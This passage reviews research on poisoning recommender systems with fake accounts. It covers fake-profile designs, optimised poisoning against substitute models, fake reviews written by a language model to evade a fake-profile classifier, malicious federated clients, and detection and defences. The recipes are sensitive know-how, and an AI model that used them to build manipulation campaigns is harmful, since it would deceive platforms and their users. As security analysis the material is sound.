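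Here $\bar{r}_u$ is the user's average rating, $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of the item, and $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between the two users' ratings. The neighbours are the 20 most similar users who have rated the item. The system starts from the user's average and adjusts it by how far the neighbours rated the item above or below their own averages.

Ana's average rating is 3.33. Ben and Dev each have a correlation of 0.97 with her on films A, B and C. Carla's correlation is −1, and the system ignores negative correlations. Ben rated film D 1.25 below his average and Dev rated it 1.75 below his, so Ana's predicted rating is 3.33 − 1.5 = 1.83. The fake profile has a correlation of 1 with Ana and rates film D 1.25 above its own average.

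| Copies of the fake profile | Predicted rating of film D |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 3.50 |

Further copies have less and less effect, and no number of them can raise the prediction above 3.33 + 1.25 = 4.58.

An item-based system compares films instead of people:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j} |s_{i,j}|}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity between films $i$ and $j$, and the sums cover the films most similar to $i$ that the user has rated. Two films are similar if the same people rate both above their own average, or both below it. The formula averages only Ana's own ratings, which the attacker can't change, so he can only change which films count as similar to film D.

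In the genuine users' ratings, only film C is similar to film D. Ana gave film C a 1, so the item-based prediction for film D is also 1. One or two copies of the fake profile don't change this. With three to five copies, no film is similar to D any more, and the formula gives no prediction. With six, film A becomes similar to D, and the prediction jumps to 5 because Ana gave film A a 5. A profile designed for this system would rate A and D 5 and B and C 1, and three copies would be enough.

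### What goes into a fake profile

A fake profile always rates the target, the item the attacker wants to promote ("push") or demote ("nuke"). It usually rates some filler items too, which make the profile resemble those of real users. Some attacks add a few selected items, chosen because many users, or the users the attacker wants to reach, have rated them. The profile leaves everything else blank.

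Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared several ways of filling in these parts. A push attack gives the target and any selected items the highest rating.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, around the average of all ratings | The overall average |
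| Average | None | Around each item's own average | The average rating of each filler item |
| Bandwagon | Items that very many people have rated | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that one group of users likes | The lowest rating | What that group likes |

The bandwagon attack works because bestsellers appear in so many profiles that a fake profile containing them shares items with almost every user's profile. The average attack needs more information, but sites often publish it. MovieLens, the film site that Lam and Riedl's research group runs, showed its users the average rating of each film.

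An attacker who could see the whole database could do better still by copying real profiles and changing only the target's rating. O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues used such copies in 2004 to show that user-based systems are vulnerable to both push and nuke attacks. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005), Burke, Mobasher and colleagues call this a perfect knowledge attack and doubt that a real attacker could match the data so closely.

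Mobasher and colleagues consider the effort of entering the ratings as well as the knowledge an attack requires. Software can enter the ratings, but a site can limit how fast a new account adds them. Under such a limit, an attack that needs a few short profiles is much more practical than one that needs many long ones.

### 100 bots among 7,463 users

Lam and Riedl used 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote or demote 22 films at once. These films had between zero and 2,654 ratings each. They ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of two recommender methods, two kinds of fake user, the two goals and the three attack sizes.

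The random bots drew their filler ratings from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matched the ratings on the site. The average bots used the same spread around each film's average. Every bot rated every film. This avoided a penalty in the user-based system, which gives less weight to neighbours who have rated few of the same films as the user.

The researchers measured the average change in the predicted ratings of the 22 films, known as the prediction shift. They also counted how many of the 22 appeared in each user's top 40, because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. These are the results for push attacks:

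| Bots | Prediction shift, user-based | Change in top-40 presence, user-based | Prediction shift, item-based | Change in top-40 presence, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random | 0.50 | +711% | 0.03 | +150% |
| 100 random | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.07 | +229% |
| 25 average | 1.03 | +1,286% | 0.36 | +158% |
| 50 average | 1.19 | +1,674% | 0.43 | +154% |
| 100 average | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.47 | +117% |

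The percentages make the two systems' results look more alike than they were, because the target films rarely appeared in anyone's top 40 before the attack. In the user-based system, a user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films before the attack and about 11.5 after 100 average bots joined. In the item-based system, the average rose from 0.24 to about 0.52, which may be too small a gain to justify the effort of an attack.

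In the user-based system, 25 average bots, or one for every 300 genuine users, produced about four fifths of the prediction shift that 100 produced.

However, these bots were far more active than real people. A genuine user had rated 134 films on average, while each bot rated all 3,404. The attacker's share of the ratings was therefore much larger than his share of the accounts:

| Bots | Share of accounts | Share of ratings |
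|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 25% |

The bots' share of raters also varied a lot by film. The 100 bots outnumbered the genuine raters of 11 of the 22 target films but made up less than 4% of the raters of the most popular one.

Mobasher and colleagues report that the average attack can work just as well against user-based systems when the bots rate only a small part of the catalogue. A site therefore wouldn't solve the problem by looking for accounts that have rated every film, though Lam and Riedl point out that these would be easy to spot.

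A colleague of Lam and Riedl suspected that the user-based system was vulnerable because it used only 20 neighbours, which the bots could easily displace. Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, though the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack. This makes sense for the less popular films, since a system can't find 500 genuine neighbours for a film that 17 people have rated.

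### Would the company notice?

Companies often check a recommender by its mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and actual ratings. None of the 24 attacks increased this error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale. The error covers all 3,404 films, but the attacker targeted only 22.

Lam and Riedl left open the possibility of detecting such attacks. A company that watched the error closely might notice a sudden rise, since researchers comparing two recommender methods sometimes treat a difference of 0.023 as significant. A user wouldn't notice, because MovieLens displayed predictions only in steps of half a point.

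Honest users may make the damage worse. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people who saw a manipulated prediction for a film tended to rate the film closer to that prediction. If that happens after an attack, some honest users will add ratings that support the fake ones.

The researchers also looked for real attacks on their own site, because a long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They found no evidence of it.

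### Nuking is different from pushing

With 100 average bots, nuke attacks reduced the target films' presence in top-40 lists by 75% in the user-based system and 71% in the item-based one. The two systems were about equally vulnerable on this measure, although the films rarely appeared in either system's lists before the attacks.

On the item-based system, 100 random bots that gave the target films the lowest rating had the opposite of the intended effect: those films appeared in top-40 lists 333% more often. Lam and Riedl weren't sure why, but in small examples they had seen an attack on an item-based system raise a film for some users while lowering it for others.

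A later article by Mobasher, Burke and two colleagues, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), describes a nuke attack that requires almost no knowledge. Each fake profile gives the target the lowest rating and gives randomly chosen filler films the highest. Against a user-based system, this "love/hate" attack lowered predictions almost twice as much as the average attack. This follows from the formula, since a 1 from somebody who gives everything else a 5 is four points below that person's usual rating. The same attack failed completely against an item-based system.

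### Films with few ratings

Lam and Riedl expected films with few ratings to be easier to manipulate. This makes sense for a user-based system, because only accounts that have rated a film can be neighbours when the system predicts a user's rating for it. If seven real people and 100 bots have rated a new film, at least 13 of the 20 neighbours will be bots, provided enough bots are similar to the user. A film with 2,000 genuine ratings gives the system far more real neighbours to choose from.

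The experiments only partly confirmed this. When 100 average bots attacked the user-based system, a film's number of ratings explained 87% of the variation in how much its top-40 presence changed, and unpopular films gained the most. But popularity was a poor guide to how far the predicted rating moved, and it didn't matter much for top-40 lists in the item-based system.

Lam and Riedl don't explain why popularity affected the lists but not the predicted ratings. One possible reason is that a bot that has rated every film has more in common with each user than most real people do, so it may be among the nearest 20 neighbours even for a popular film. The sample was also small, at 22 films.

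They had also expected films that divide opinion to be easier to manipulate, but found no such relationship. A film's likability helped predict its prediction shift in both systems, but not its change in top-40 presence.

They advised protecting new items by getting some early ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics, because new products are the most worth pushing and start with no ratings.

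### Aiming at one group of users

Lam and Riedl recommended item-based systems because they resisted the bots better. They also suspected that attacks on a smaller group of users would be more effective, and other researchers soon confirmed this.

Burke and colleagues explain that the average attack does little to an item-based system because its fake profiles all give any particular item roughly the same rating. They therefore add little information about which items are rated alike. To push a book to one reader, a fake profile has to rate that book and her favourites alike, and rate other books differently. In an example with eight genuine users, five such profiles raised the similarity between the pushed book and the reader's favourite from −0.78 to 0.77.

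That attack isn't practical, because the attacker must know what each victim likes and create a new set of profiles for each one. The segment attack instead targets a group whose taste is easy to guess. The maker of a horror film knows without seeing anyone's ratings that horror fans tend to like *Psycho* and *The Shining*. He loses little by ignoring everyone else, since people who dislike horror probably wouldn't watch his film anyway.

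Mobasher and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings. They pushed 50 different films and averaged the results. With attack sizes of up to 15%, the average attack shifted predictions much less in the item-based system than in the user-based one. On the item-based system, the bandwagon attack had slightly less effect than the average attack.

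The segment attack was aimed at horror fans, defined as users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The fake profiles gave the top rating to these films and the target, and a 1 to everything else. The attack had some effect on users in general and a much larger effect on horror fans. It shifted predictions for those fans more than the average attack did, although the average attack requires more knowledge.

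Adding fake profiles equal to 1% of the number of users put the target film in about 30% of top-ten lists. In a system with 943 users, that is nine or ten profiles.

The attack didn't need a very precise definition of the group either. The effect was largest among people who liked three of the five horror films, but it was still strong among people who liked two. Mobasher and colleagues also confirmed the results for a group defined by Harrison Ford's films.

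The segment attack therefore removes much of the advantage that Lam and Riedl found in item-based systems. Their bots targeted all 7,463 users, the kind of attack that item-based systems resist best.

### How much does the attacker have to know?

The fake profiles in the 2007 tests were also much shorter than Lam and Riedl's. Against the user-based system, the average attack worked best when each profile rated 3% of the films, or about 50. It could move a film from the overall average of 3.6 to the top of the five-point scale. The bandwagon attack, which used one popular film and the same amount of filler, moved predictions almost as far. At an attack size of 10%, it put the target film in more top lists than the average attack did.

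In an attack of this size, fake users make up about 9% of the accounts. But if each rates about 50 films, they supply less than 5% of the ratings, because genuine users in this dataset rated 106 films on average. So these attacks didn't depend on fake users being unusually active, although the fake users in Lam and Riedl's experiments were.

O'Mahony and colleagues (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, also found that attacks can succeed when the attacker knows very little about the items and ratings, but knowing the formula helps a great deal. The neighbour formula uses the difference between a profile's rating of the target and its average rating, so an attacker can increase a fake profile's influence by rating everything else low. The profile can still look similar to real users if it gives well-liked films a 2 and the others a 1, because correlation depends on the pattern of ratings, not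 their level.

A fake profile that rates films A, B and C as 2, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with Ana's. It rates film D 5, which is 2.5 above its average, whereas the earlier fake's rating for D was 1.25 above its average. One such profile raises the prediction from 1.83 to 3.17, while one copy of the earlier fake raised it to 2.77.

On the data with 943 users, fake profiles that used this trick to rate about 100 popular films put the target in the top ten for 65% of users at an attack size of 2%. An average attack of the same size, using the most frequently rated films as filler, did so for 3% of users.

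### A limit on the average damage

All these attacks exploit how a system picks its neighbours. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved that another family of recommenders, which they call linear, limits the average damage whatever ratings the attackers enter.

A linear recommender learns how probable each possible set of ratings is. If it trains on honest and fake profiles together, the result is a weighted average of what it would have learned from each group alone. Let $r$ be the fake share and let $x$ be any series of ratings by one user. Then

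$$P_{\text{all}}(x) = (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}}(x) + r\,P_{\text{fake}}(x) \;\ge\; (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}}(x)$$

The fake profiles can therefore reduce the probability of an honest user's ratings by a factor of at most $1/(1-r)$. If 10% of the profiles are fake, a series of ratings that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 still has a probability of at least 0.9 in 1,000.

Yan and Van Roy measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the honest and the manipulated probabilities. For a series of ratings, the divergences of the individual predictions add up to the divergence of the whole series. The total is thus at most $\ln(1/(1-r))$, however many items the user rates. Dividing by the number of ratings, $n$, gives the average:

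$$\text{distortion} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Each time a user's rating contradicts the fake profiles, the system gives those profiles less weight in its later predictions for that user.

If users only say whether they like something, the loss of accuracy is at most the square root of half the distortion. The table shows this limit in percentage points:

| Fake share | After 5 ratings | After 22 ratings | After 100 ratings |
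|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 18.9 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

Yan and Van Roy give the example of a system that is right 80% of the time without manipulation. If 10% of its data are fake, it can limit the drop in accuracy to about 5 percentage points by asking each new user for 21 ratings before recommending anything. Halving that limit takes four times as many ratings.

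They say that attackers provide 10% of all ratings in this example, but $r$ in the proof is the fraction of profiles that are fake. A linear recommender gives every profile the same weight, however many ratings it contains. Lam and Riedl's 100 bots would therefore count as 1.3% in this formula, even though they entered a quarter of the ratings.

The guarantee doesn't extend to nearest-neighbour systems. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which half the profiles are fake, and each fake copies a genuine profile but fills its blanks with wrong ratings. For every second item, a third of the neighbours then have wrong ratings, and the distortion doesn't shrink however many items the user rates.

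Yan and Van Roy also tested recommenders on Netflix data, using 4,000 genuine profiles and 500 films. Fake profiles made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total and promoted half of the films. A linear method and a nearly linear one stayed within the theoretical limit, while a nearest-neighbour method with 10 neighbours far exceeded it. The robust methods were reasonably accurate but not competitive with Netflix's own system, and Yan and Van Roy don't recommend using them as they are.

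The bound limits the average distortion over all the items a user rates, and Yan and Van Roy say that it doesn't protect any particular product. They chose an average because a company doesn't know how many manipulators there are or what they want. But a film maker promoting one film can concentrate all the distortion the bound allows on that film.

He can also concentrate it on a few users. Suppose a linear system has 900 genuine profiles, nine of them from horror fans, and an attacker adds 100 fakes that rate his film highly and everything else as a horror fan would. When another horror fan joins, the system finds nine genuine profiles that match her taste and 100 fake ones, so about 92% of its prediction for that film comes from the attacker. Rating more films doesn't help her, because the fakes' ratings of those films match hers too. The bound still holds, because horror fans are only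 1% of the genuine users and the system's predictions for everyone else barely change.

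## How far have optimised attacks reduced the number of fake accounts needed?

Optimised attacks have used as few as five fake accounts to promote a book in a dataset of about 22,000 users, but the book was recommended to only about four of the users tested. Attacks on federated recommenders reached far more users. In one test, about six malicious clients (0.1%) put a film in the top five recommendations of nearly all 6,040 users.

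In the older attacks, a person wrote a rule for filling in the fake profiles, such as giving top ratings to the bestsellers and the target. In an optimised attack, a program calculates which entries would help the target most and fills in the profiles with them.

### Profiles computed against a substitute

Much of this research concerns matrix factorisation, in which the recommender learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. To predict how much user $u$ will like item $i$, it multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

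$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mathbf{u}_u^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i$$

Suppose the first number stands for horror and the second for comedy, although real ones rarely have such a clear meaning. Ana prefers comedies, so her list is (0.2, 0.9). Film D's list is (0.8, 0.1), so her score for it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.25. If the attacker adds fake users who watch a lot of comedies and also film D, training might move the film's list to (0.6, 0.7). Ana's score for the film would then rise to 0.75, even though her own record hasn't changed.

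The attacker can't see the company's model, so he trains a substitute:

1. He collects real users' ratings or purchases, for example from a public dataset, and adds a first set of fake profiles.
2. He trains his own recommender on the mixture.
3. He calculates how a small change to each entry in the fake profiles would affect the target's position in real users' lists.
4. He makes the most helpful changes, keeps each profile within a set length, and returns to step 2.

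In symbols, he looks for the fake profiles $\hat{X}$ that solve

$$\min_{\hat{X}}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(X, \hat{X}; \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the real data, $\theta$ are the substitute's weights, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is lower when the target is recommended more to real users. The optimisation is difficult because every change to the fake profiles also changes the trained model.

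Li, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to matrix factorisation in 2016 (*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*). In 2020, Tang, Wen and Wang argued that earlier attacks calculated step 3 inaccurately, and they proposed a more exact method (*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks against Recommender Systems*).

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, tested both attacks again alongside their own. They used MovieLens data on 6,014 users and added 1% fake users, or 60 accounts. The data recorded only which films each person had liked, so a fake profile was simply a list of films. The table shows the percentage of real users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20:

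| Attack | WRMF | BPR | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Targets plus random films | 6.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Attack from 2016 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Attack from 2020 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Attack from 2020 with SharpAP | 7.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

WRMF is a standard form of matrix factorisation. BPR is trained to rank the items a user chose above the ones they didn't. LightGCN passes information along the links between users and items.

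Optimisation helps, since the random profiles achieved almost nothing. But even the 2020 attack reached only about 78 more users on WRMF, the model the attackers also used as their substitute. Lam and Riedl's 100 bots had a much larger effect with a similar share of accounts, but they supplied a quarter of all ratings. The 60 accounts used here could list at most 38 films each, or about 1% of the records in total.

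### When the substitute is the wrong model

The 2020 attack did better against WRMF than against other recommenders because it had adapted to the substitute's peculiarities. SharpAP, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, tries to prevent this. Before each change to the fake profiles, it shifts the substitute's weights a little in whichever direction hurts the attack most. It then improves the profiles against this less favourable version:

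$$\min_{\hat{X}}\; \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^* + \Delta)$$

The theoretical argument for SharpAP assumes that the company's model has weights close to the substitute's. This is doubtful, because two models with very different weights can make identical predictions. For example, swapping the horror and comedy positions in every list of weights changes no predictions. Still, SharpAP improved the attack results against all five recommenders in the experiments, so it may work for other reasons.

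The gains were much smaller on a larger dataset of Amazon books, with 52,643 users and 91,599 books. Adding 1% fake accounts, or 526, raised the share of users who saw a target book by at most 0.09 percentage points across all combinations of attack and recommender. That is about 48 people, or more than ten fake accounts for each additional person reached.

In the experiment with random profiles on this dataset, all 526 fake profiles included the target books, while the average book had only 33 records. Yet the share of users who saw a target rose only from 0.162% to 0.163%. So an attacker can supply most of the records about an item and still achieve very little if the rest of each fake profile doesn't connect the item with what real people like.

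Xie and colleagues also found that popular items were easier to promote than unpopular ones. On MovieLens, the best attack on WRMF raised the figure from 8.7% to 14.3% for popular targets and from 0.26% to 0.62% for unpopular ones. The unpopular films gained more proportionally, but few users saw them even after the attack.

### A bridge to the target

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of fake accounts needed by promoting a second item, which they call the trigger item, along with the target. Suppose a publisher wants to sell an obscure cookbook to people who mostly buy thrillers. It is hard to make the system connect the cookbook with these readers directly, but a particular thriller may be easy to promote to them. The fake accounts buy both books, so that as the thriller rises in these readers' recommendations, the cookbook rises with it.

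The segment attack, described earlier, also connected the target with items that a group likes, but the attacker had to guess which items to use. IndirectAD tests each candidate on the substitute model. It runs one round of optimisation to promote that item and picks the item for which this round helps most. The fake profiles start with random purchases plus the trigger and the target, and the program then improves them for both goals at once:

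$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{target}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{trigger}}$$

The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives both items equal weight. Testing all 20,679 books as possible triggers took about 3.4 hours, while testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker has the records of half the users and doesn't know which recommender the company uses. They prepared the fake profiles with WRMF as the substitute, then tested them on WRMF and on two neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. These are the results for WRMF, as the percentage of targeted users who had the item in their top 20:

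| Dataset | Users | Fake accounts at 0.1% and 0.05% | No attack | IndirectAD, 0.1% | IndirectAD, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 and 5 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| Amazon Arts | 19,008 | 9 and 4 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Steam (games) | 31,971 | 15 and 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 and 1 | 5.4 to 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The numbers of fake accounts look too low for the stated percentages because the researchers calculated those percentages from the half of the users that the attacker could see. On MovieLens, 0.05% of all 6,040 users would be three accounts, but the experiment used one. The final models learned from all users' data, so the true malicious shares were about half of the stated ones.

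The attack also worked on the neural networks, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. On Amazon Books, ten accounts put the target in the top 20 for 0.76% of targeted users on both networks. Five accounts did so for 0.10% on ItemAE and 0.48% on Mult-VAE. The closest comparable attack, the one from 2020, scored zero on WRMF with both ten and five accounts.

### What counts as noticeable

Mao and colleagues describe the effect of a 0.05% share of fake accounts as noticeable. On Amazon Books, the published percentages are consistent with an effect on 12 of 1,050 people with ten fake accounts, and on 4 with five. An effect this small would hardly be worth the publisher's effort.

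These 1,050 people also came from a single group with similar tastes, which suits the attack. When the researchers targeted a random third of all users, ten accounts reached 0.40% of them, but five reached only 0.01%, or roughly one user in 8,500.

IndirectAD's advantage over the 2020 attack isn't stable either. In a separate test with randomly chosen users, IndirectAD reached 0.74% at the higher share and the older attack 0.31%. At the lower share, the figures were 0.19% and 0.15%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

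The attack had no clear effect on MovieLens. Without an attack, Mult-VAE recommended the target to 6.4% of users in one run and 7.0% in another. The attack seemed to add only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, less than the difference between those two runs.

Some attacks on neighbour-based systems worked with less than 1% of accounts long before IndirectAD, although Mao and colleagues present their result as a reduction from the 1% that earlier attacks needed. Lam and Riedl's 25 bots were 0.3% of accounts and had a far larger effect than IndirectAD, but each bot rated thousands of films. IndirectAD's advance is therefore that a few accounts with ordinary-looking profiles can have some effect on newer recommenders.

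The average book in this dataset had only about eight records, so ten fake accounts would supply more than half of the records about such a book while making up 0.05% of users. On a service with a thousand times as many users, a typical item might have far more genuine records. Mao and colleagues say that their results aren't direct evidence about large commercial platforms, and that a real attacker would also have to get past checks on new accounts, bots and fraud. Their experiments don't show whether an attacker on a larger platform would need the same share of accounts, the same number, or something in between.

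### Fake reviews written by a language model

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects when each fake account also writes reviews. The attack, RAGAN, has three parts. The first generates fake ratings and prompts a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to write matching reviews, using real reviews of similar products as examples. The second is a substitute recommender that estimates how well the fake profiles promote the target. The third classifies profiles as fake or real, and the first learns to generate profiles that the third misclassifies as real.

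Some recommenders use reviews as well as ratings. The table shows how often one of them, DeepCoNN, put the target in a user's top ten, which never happened without an attack.

| Dataset | Users | 0.5% fake | 1% fake | 3% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | 1,429 | 33% | 40% | 56% |
| Amazon car products | 2,928 | 18% | 22% | 46% |
| Yelp | 1,599 | 8% | 12% | 26% |

On the musical instruments data, 0.5% is about seven accounts. An earlier attack that wrote its reviews with GPT-2, a much weaker language model, reached 12% of users with the same share of fake accounts.

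The datasets are tiny, however, so the percentages are misleading. The average musical instrument had about 11 reviews. A 3% share of fake accounts adds 43 reviews to the target, which would make it one of the most reviewed products in the catalogue. Even the simple random attack put the target in the top ten recommendations for 26% of users on the WRMF recommender.

RAGAN did better still on WRMF, with 63%. WRMF doesn't use reviews, so the text can't have influenced it directly, and the ratings must have been better chosen. Yang and colleagues trained their substitute on reviews, which may have improved the program's choice of products for each fake account to rate. Human moderators and customers are also more likely to believe good text.

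### Federated recommenders

A recommender can also train by federated learning, where each phone keeps its user's list of numbers and sends the server only changes to the items' lists. A malicious client can fabricate those changes, whereas a fake shopper can only add false purchases.

Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, studied an attacker who wants to promote an item to one group and hide it from everybody else, such as a seller of supplements who targets older people. The attacker picks a few items that the group uses, for example medicines and walking sticks. Each malicious client then does the following:

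1. It invents users who like those items and users who don't, and pushes the two groups' lists of numbers apart.
2. It works out which changes to the target's list would raise its score for the first group and lower it for the second.
3. It also moves the target's list closer to those of the items the group uses, and sends all these changes to the server.

The clients don't need to see any real user's data. These are the results:

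| Dataset | Users | Malicious share of clients | Targeted users with the item in their top five | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% |
| Steam | 3,753 | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% |

The attack was less selective than these percentages suggest, because the targeted groups were very small. The published figures for MovieLens 100K are consistent with a target group of seven people and 935 people outside it. If so, the attack reached all seven, but also 59 of the others.

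Spattack's new feature was selectiveness. Older attacks were already effective when the attacker didn't care who saw the item. With the same 0.1% malicious share on MovieLens 1M, two of them put the target item in the top five for every user in both groups. Those two attacks made recommendations somewhat worse in general, which could alert the company, while Spattack didn't make them measurably worse on this dataset.

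The results resemble those of the backdoor experiments with rare phrases. Most honest clients have little data on any particular film, so few of them counteract the malicious changes. Some robust rules even made the attack stronger. Yan and colleagues suggest that rules such as Bulyan weaken the honest updates about an item because there are so few of them, which lets the malicious updates dominate.

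On both MovieLens datasets, the median was the only one of seven defences that kept the target out of the group's top ten. Under the other six, 71% to 100% of the group still saw it. But the median stopped working once the malicious share reached 1%, and it made the recommendations noticeably worse because it also discards most of what honest clients send.

These figures don't apply to an ordinary shopping site, which trains its own model. A 0.1% share of fake shoppers is much less dangerous than the same share of clients who control the updates they send to a shared model.

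### How much can an outsider learn?

Nearly all the attackers described so far had a lot of information. Xie and colleagues gave theirs all the real data, and Mao and colleagues gave theirs data on half the users. Such access is plausible when a company has published a large dataset, as Amazon and Netflix have done. Otherwise attackers have to collect the data page by page from the website, which may block them.

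*On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, by Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, simulated an attacker who gathers data by crawling the site. The crawler started at the target's page and followed links between items and the users who had rated them. The most efficient version always chose the page with the most ratings as its next stop. It stopped after visiting 0.5% of all user and item pages. The attacker then used the collected data to create fake profiles for standard attacks, such as the average and bandwagon attacks, against a neighbour-based recommender.

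The fake profiles equalled 5% of the genuine users, a hundred times the lower share in the IndirectAD experiments. That would be about 940 fake accounts on a dataset of 18,891 Goodreads users, and about 24,000 on the Netflix data. Every attack with crawled data failed on the larger datasets. No attack worked on BookCrossing either, a small dataset with 1,891 users but 17,631 books. The attacks worked on Filmtrust, which has 1,507 users and 2,071 films, unless the crawling program had chosen pages at random.

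Aiolli and colleagues conclude that crawling yields valuable information about a competitor but usually not enough for a successful attack. In most cases, the fake profiles raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, which wasn't enough to put the target in the top ten.

Their study is good evidence against the claim that anyone with a web browser and some fake accounts can manipulate a large recommender. But they didn't test optimised attacks, which might make better use of the same partial data. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have manipulated real services in experiments, including YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. So the failure of standard attacks in a simulation doesn't mean that real sites are safe.

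### What real fraudulent reviews do

Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, in *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*, used real suspicious reviews rather than a simulated attack. They trained five recommenders on Yelp and Amazon data, once with the suspected spammers and once without.

| Dataset | Users | Spammers among users | Change in predicted rating of attacked items |
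|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 14.9% | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 20.3% | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 3.6% | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 4.1% | 0.10 to 0.11 |

Simulated attacks had moved predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The real effect was several times smaller, even with a fifth of all users counted as spammers. The attacked items also appeared in users' top five recommendations about as often with the spammers as without them. Shrestha and colleagues doubt that changes this small are enough to promote or demote a product.

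The result is reassuring about fraud at the time, but much less reassuring about a deliberate attack on a recommender. The spammers were many people promoting different products, whereas a simulated attacker concentrates all his accounts on the same few targets. Users in these datasets also averaged fewer than two ratings each. An account that has rated only one hotel can raise that hotel's average score, but it gives a recommender no way to match it to similar users. The spammers were probably trying to influence people who read reviews rather than the recommender.

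The labels are uncertain as well. On Yelp, anyone with at least one review hidden by Yelp's own filter counted as a spammer. On Amazon, the label applied to anyone who had written a four- or five-star review that at most 40% of voters found helpful. Some of those people were surely honest customers who wrote poor reviews. If so, the true share of spammers was lower, and part of the measured change came from removing genuine opinions.

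Averages also hid some of the damage. On Amazon, removing the spammers made predictions slightly worse for people with typical tastes. For the 25% to 29% of honest users whose ratings differed from the majority's, it improved predictions in most of the cases where it made a significant difference.

### Finding the fakes

A company can try to remove fake accounts before training. Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD against the detector Catch the Black Sheep, which starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion to connected users and items. They scored the detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector scored at most 0.22.

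A score far below 0.5 can still help identify fake accounts, because it means the detector consistently rated them as less suspicious than real people. A company that knew this could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78, so the attacker can't rely on having escaped detection altogether.

A simpler detector, based on which items appeared together in each profile, scored 0.72 with ten fakes and 0.67 with five. Attackers can make detection harder by pairing the trigger and the target in only some of the fake profiles. With ten fakes, pairing them in 30% of the profiles lowered the score to 0.61 but also cut the share of users reached from 0.74% to 0.40%.

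The small number of fakes makes them harder for the company to find. Even if a far better detector placed all five fakes among the most suspicious 1% of 21,970 accounts, the company would still have to investigate about 220 accounts, 215 of them genuine.

It may be easier to look for suspicious pairs of items, as Mao and colleagues suggest. Suppose 200 of 22,000 genuine users bought a thriller, 10 bought a cookbook, and nobody bought both. If five fake accounts then buy both, the company sees five joint purchases, about 36 times the 0.14 expected by chance. However, genuine purchases of two volumes in the same series would look much the same.

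Optimised profiles can also be harder to tell from real users than older ones. In a plot by Xie and colleagues, the fake users from the 2020 attack formed tight clusters, while those from SharpAP were scattered among real users. A fake-user detector reduced SharpAP's hit rate on BPR only from 1.8% to 1.6%.

### Guarantees for a given number of fakes

Other defences limit what fake users can achieve without identifying them. In *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a company trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and recommends the items that most of them choose. A few fake users can affect only the recommenders whose samples include them.

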